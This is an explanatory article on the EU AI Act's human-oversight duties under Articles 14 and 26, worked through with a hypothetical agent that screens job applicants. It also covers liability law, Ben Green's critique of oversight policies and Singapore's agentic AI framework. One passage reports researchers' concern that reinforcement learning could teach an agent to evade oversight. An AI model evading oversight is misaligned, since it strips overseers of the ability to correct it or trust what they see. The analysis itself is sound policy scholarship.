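Adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission (2026) published non-binding draft guidelines on classification in May. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* explains that, under the draft, a tool that ranks applicants stays high-risk even if an HR manager signs off on the final hire. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, explains that a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. Splitting the tool into one program that analyses applications and another that filters them probably wouldn't change the classification either, because the draft treats the two steps as one high-risk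 process, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. An agent reads the CVs, scores the applicants, emails rejections to the lowest-scoring 1,800 and passes the other 200 to a recruiter, who also oversees the agent.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the law's text in five paragraphs. The first requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use, but the article does not define "effectively". The second gives the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For the recruitment agent, the obvious risk is discrimination, and a foreseeable misuse would be to treat a score meant for sorting applications as an automatic cut-off.

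The third paragraph scales the measures to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The fourth lists what the overseer must be able to do:

| The overseer must be able to | With the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| Understand its abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | She knows that it handles foreign qualifications badly, and can see if it rejects everyone from one college |
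| Stay aware of automation bias | The screen reminds her that the score can be wrong, or hides it until she has read the CV |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows whether 62 means a 62 per cent chance of being suitable or a better score than 62 per cent of applicants |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | She can put a rejected applicant back in the pool |
| Intervene or stop it safely | She can halt the e-mails without losing any applications |

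The clause on automation bias is the weakest, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. The doctors who reasoned worse after wrong advice from a language model had all completed a 20-hour course on AI.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each rejection. A recruiter who can watch the agent, reverse its decisions and stop it is on the loop, and that may be enough to comply. However, Article 22 of the GDPR separately restricts decisions made by automated processing alone.

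The ability to reverse a decision is of little use to someone who never sees the decision. Suppose 5 per cent of the rejections, or 90, are wrong. If the recruiter sees only the 200 applicants the agent passed on, she cannot catch any of these errors. The provider could instead have the agent hold the rejection e-mails for three days and show her 100 rejections chosen at random. About five of those would be wrong. Correcting them would help only five people directly, but finding them would also give her a reason to stop the agent before it sends the rest.

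The fifth paragraph concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a list of names. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because the second person can catch the first person's mistakes. If each person wrongly confirms one false match in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 100 gets past both, compared with one in ten if the second person copies the first.

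EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The exception covers some of the uses where a false match does the most harm, since a mistaken identification by the police can lead to an arrest.

### What the provider and the employer each owe

Article 14 is mainly about the provider's design. The deployer's duties are in Article 26, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. For the recruitment agent, these and related articles divide the work roughly as follows:

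| Matter | Provider of the agent | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Builds the means to override and stop it | Follows the instructions for use |
| People | Explains what overseers need to know and do | Appoints overseers with competence, training, authority and support |
| Data | Develops and tests the agent on suitable data | Makes sure that the data it controls are relevant and representative |
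| Problems | Monitors how the agent performs after the sale | Monitors its use, reports risks and suspends it if necessary |
| Records | Makes the agent keep logs automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Notice | Writes the instructions | Tells applicants that it uses the agent |

If a hiring agent has no "restore" button for applicants it rejects, the provider has probably failed in its duty. If the button exists but the employer has told the recruiter never to use it, the employer has failed, because she lacks the authority to overrule the agent. An employer that gives her ten seconds per applicant has arguably denied her the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload.

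The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the requirement that overseers be competent and trained. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), a study of public services, criticised the draft for paying little attention to overseers' responsibilities. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, McClune (2026) still complains that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the duty. The Act does make the employer responsible for choosing the overseer, but it does not specify whether that should be a recruiter, a manager or a contractor.

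The Act places these duties on companies and public bodies, not on the recruiter personally. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller firms. The Act does not stop an employer from disciplining the recruiter under her contract.

Under Article 25, an employer can also become the provider without building anything, if it takes a general office agent that is not high-risk and changes its purpose to screening applicants. The employer then takes on the design duties for a system whose inner workings it may not know. The original provider must provide documentation, information about known failures and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with duties it cannot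 fulfil, in which case it should not use the agent for hiring.

### The new dates and the older systems

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national authorities. The regulation left Article 14 unchanged but weakened a general duty to train staff in AI. Companies must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

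Whether the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply depends partly on when a system first goes on sale. If a provider puts a recruitment agent on the market in November 2027, the rules will not apply to it unless its design later changes significantly. The provider may keep selling new copies of the same design without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

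This exemption suits a product that stays the same for years, but companies update agents often. Replacing the language model inside an agent could well be a significant change, though the Omnibus does not settle whether it is. A provider therefore has some reason to call a new model a minor update, or to postpone an improvement that would bring the whole agent under the rules.

### Guidance, standards and agents

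The Commission has not yet explained in detail what effective oversight requires. Its draft guidelines cover only classification. The Omnibus requires it to issue further guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which include both oversight articles, but sets no deadline. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14.

Technical standards may matter more than the guidelines. If a provider follows an officially recognised European standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. According to Nannini and colleagues, it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026, and the standards bodies aimed to finish the full set of standards by the end of the year. Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to object before the text is nearly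 final. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to address the lack of openness.

Agents barely appear in the official texts. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, had issued no guidance on agents by early 2026. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies" in a set of codes that describe which technologies an outside assessor is qualified to examine.

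Nannini and colleagues think that the Act's general wording covers agents but that some agents cannot comply with it. They worry that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could teach an agent to evade oversight. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways that nobody can trace. The limits the recruiter learned about in her training would then no longer match those of the agent she is using.

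### Compensation is a separate matter

Fines for poor oversight go to public funds, so a job applicant who wants compensation needs another law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will seldom help her. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. But the directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Lost wages from a job she never got are a purely economic loss, and neither that nor discrimination is enough for a claim. She would have to rely on equality law, data protection law or national negligence rules.

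A patient has a better chance of compensation. Suppose that screening software wrongly marks a mammogram as low-risk, the radiologist agrees, and the delay in treatment harms the patient. If the software is defective and the defect contributed to the harm, the radiologist's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes her. The Florida jury, by contrast, made Tesla pay compensatory damages only for its own third of the fault.

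The oversight duty can also help such a patient indirectly. A court must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, although the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Once Article 14 applies to medical software, a program designed without a workable way for radiologists to overrule it might be presumed defective for that reason. The patient would still have to prove that the defect caused her injury, but courts can ease this burden when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

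A companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have linked oversight to compensation more directly in claims that depend on someone's fault. Courts could in some circumstances have presumed that a deployer's failure to monitor a high-risk system as instructed, or to suspend it when necessary, caused the system's harmful output. The Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims must therefore use national fault rules, which differ from country to country, and the rejected applicant may have to prove what would have happened if the recruiter had overseen the system properly.

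### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that laws requiring human oversight of algorithms can do harm even when agencies obey them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to overrule an algorithm at their discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. All of them depended on people being able to correct the algorithm. Green reviewed the research and concluded that people mostly cannot, because they follow bad advice, reject good advice and judge an algorithm's accuracy poorly.

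If he is right, an ineffective overseer is worse than none, because the agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. That makes it easier for the agency to adopt the algorithm. When the algorithm fails, the official can become a moral crumple zone, as Uber's operator partly did.

Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. A public employer that wanted to use the recruitment agent would have to test whether recruiters advance good applicants to whom the agent gave low scores. If they did not, the employer could not cite their oversight to justify buying the agent.

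Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it requires providers to make oversight possible, rather than just adding a human supervisor to a finished system. It also requires risk management, suitable data and accuracy, and Article 14 presents oversight as a safeguard in particular for risks that remain after those other measures. A provider that sold the recruitment agent with unexplained scores and no way to reverse them could not blame the recruiter for its own breach. Her signature would not change the agent's high-risk status either.

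This answers Green's point about blame better than his point about evidence. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. A provider could supply every control in the table above and still sell a system whose overseers miss most errors. The provider of a recruitment agent also assesses its own compliance, because the Act currently provides outside assessors for only one Annex III use, biometric systems. An authority can investigate later, but by then employers may have rejected thousands of applicants.

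A strict reading of "effectively" would bring the Act closer to Green's proposal. Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, the provider of the recruitment agent would need evidence that oversight reduces harm, for example from a test with planted cases like the one suggested for loan officers. The Commission could ask for such tests in its coming guidelines. The Act also lets national governments keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better, according to a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), though whether job applicants count as workers may depend on national law.

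### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, government guidance written specifically for agents and separate from the research priorities in the Singapore Consensus. It recommends that organisations assess risks beforehand, limit what an agent can reach, keep people meaningfully accountable, test and monitor agents, and give users the information and training they need.

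The framework's approach to oversight is closer to the approval gates in coding agents than to Article 14. It recommends that organisations decide in advance at which checkpoints an agent needs a person's approval, especially before actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo. It also warns of automation bias and recommends checking whether people's oversight still works. That recommendation partly meets Green's demand for evidence, but it does not make the evidence a condition of using the agent.

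Following this advice would probably mean adding a checkpoint before the 1,800 rejection e-mails go out, whereas under Article 14 it might be enough that a recruiter can stop or reverse the rejections. The advice would also apply to the invoice agent and the coding agents, which the EU's high-risk rules mostly leave out. But the framework is voluntary, so an employer could remove the checkpoint to save time without facing a penalty under it. A checkpoint also would not guarantee a careful review, since a recruiter could approve all 1,800 rejections with one click.
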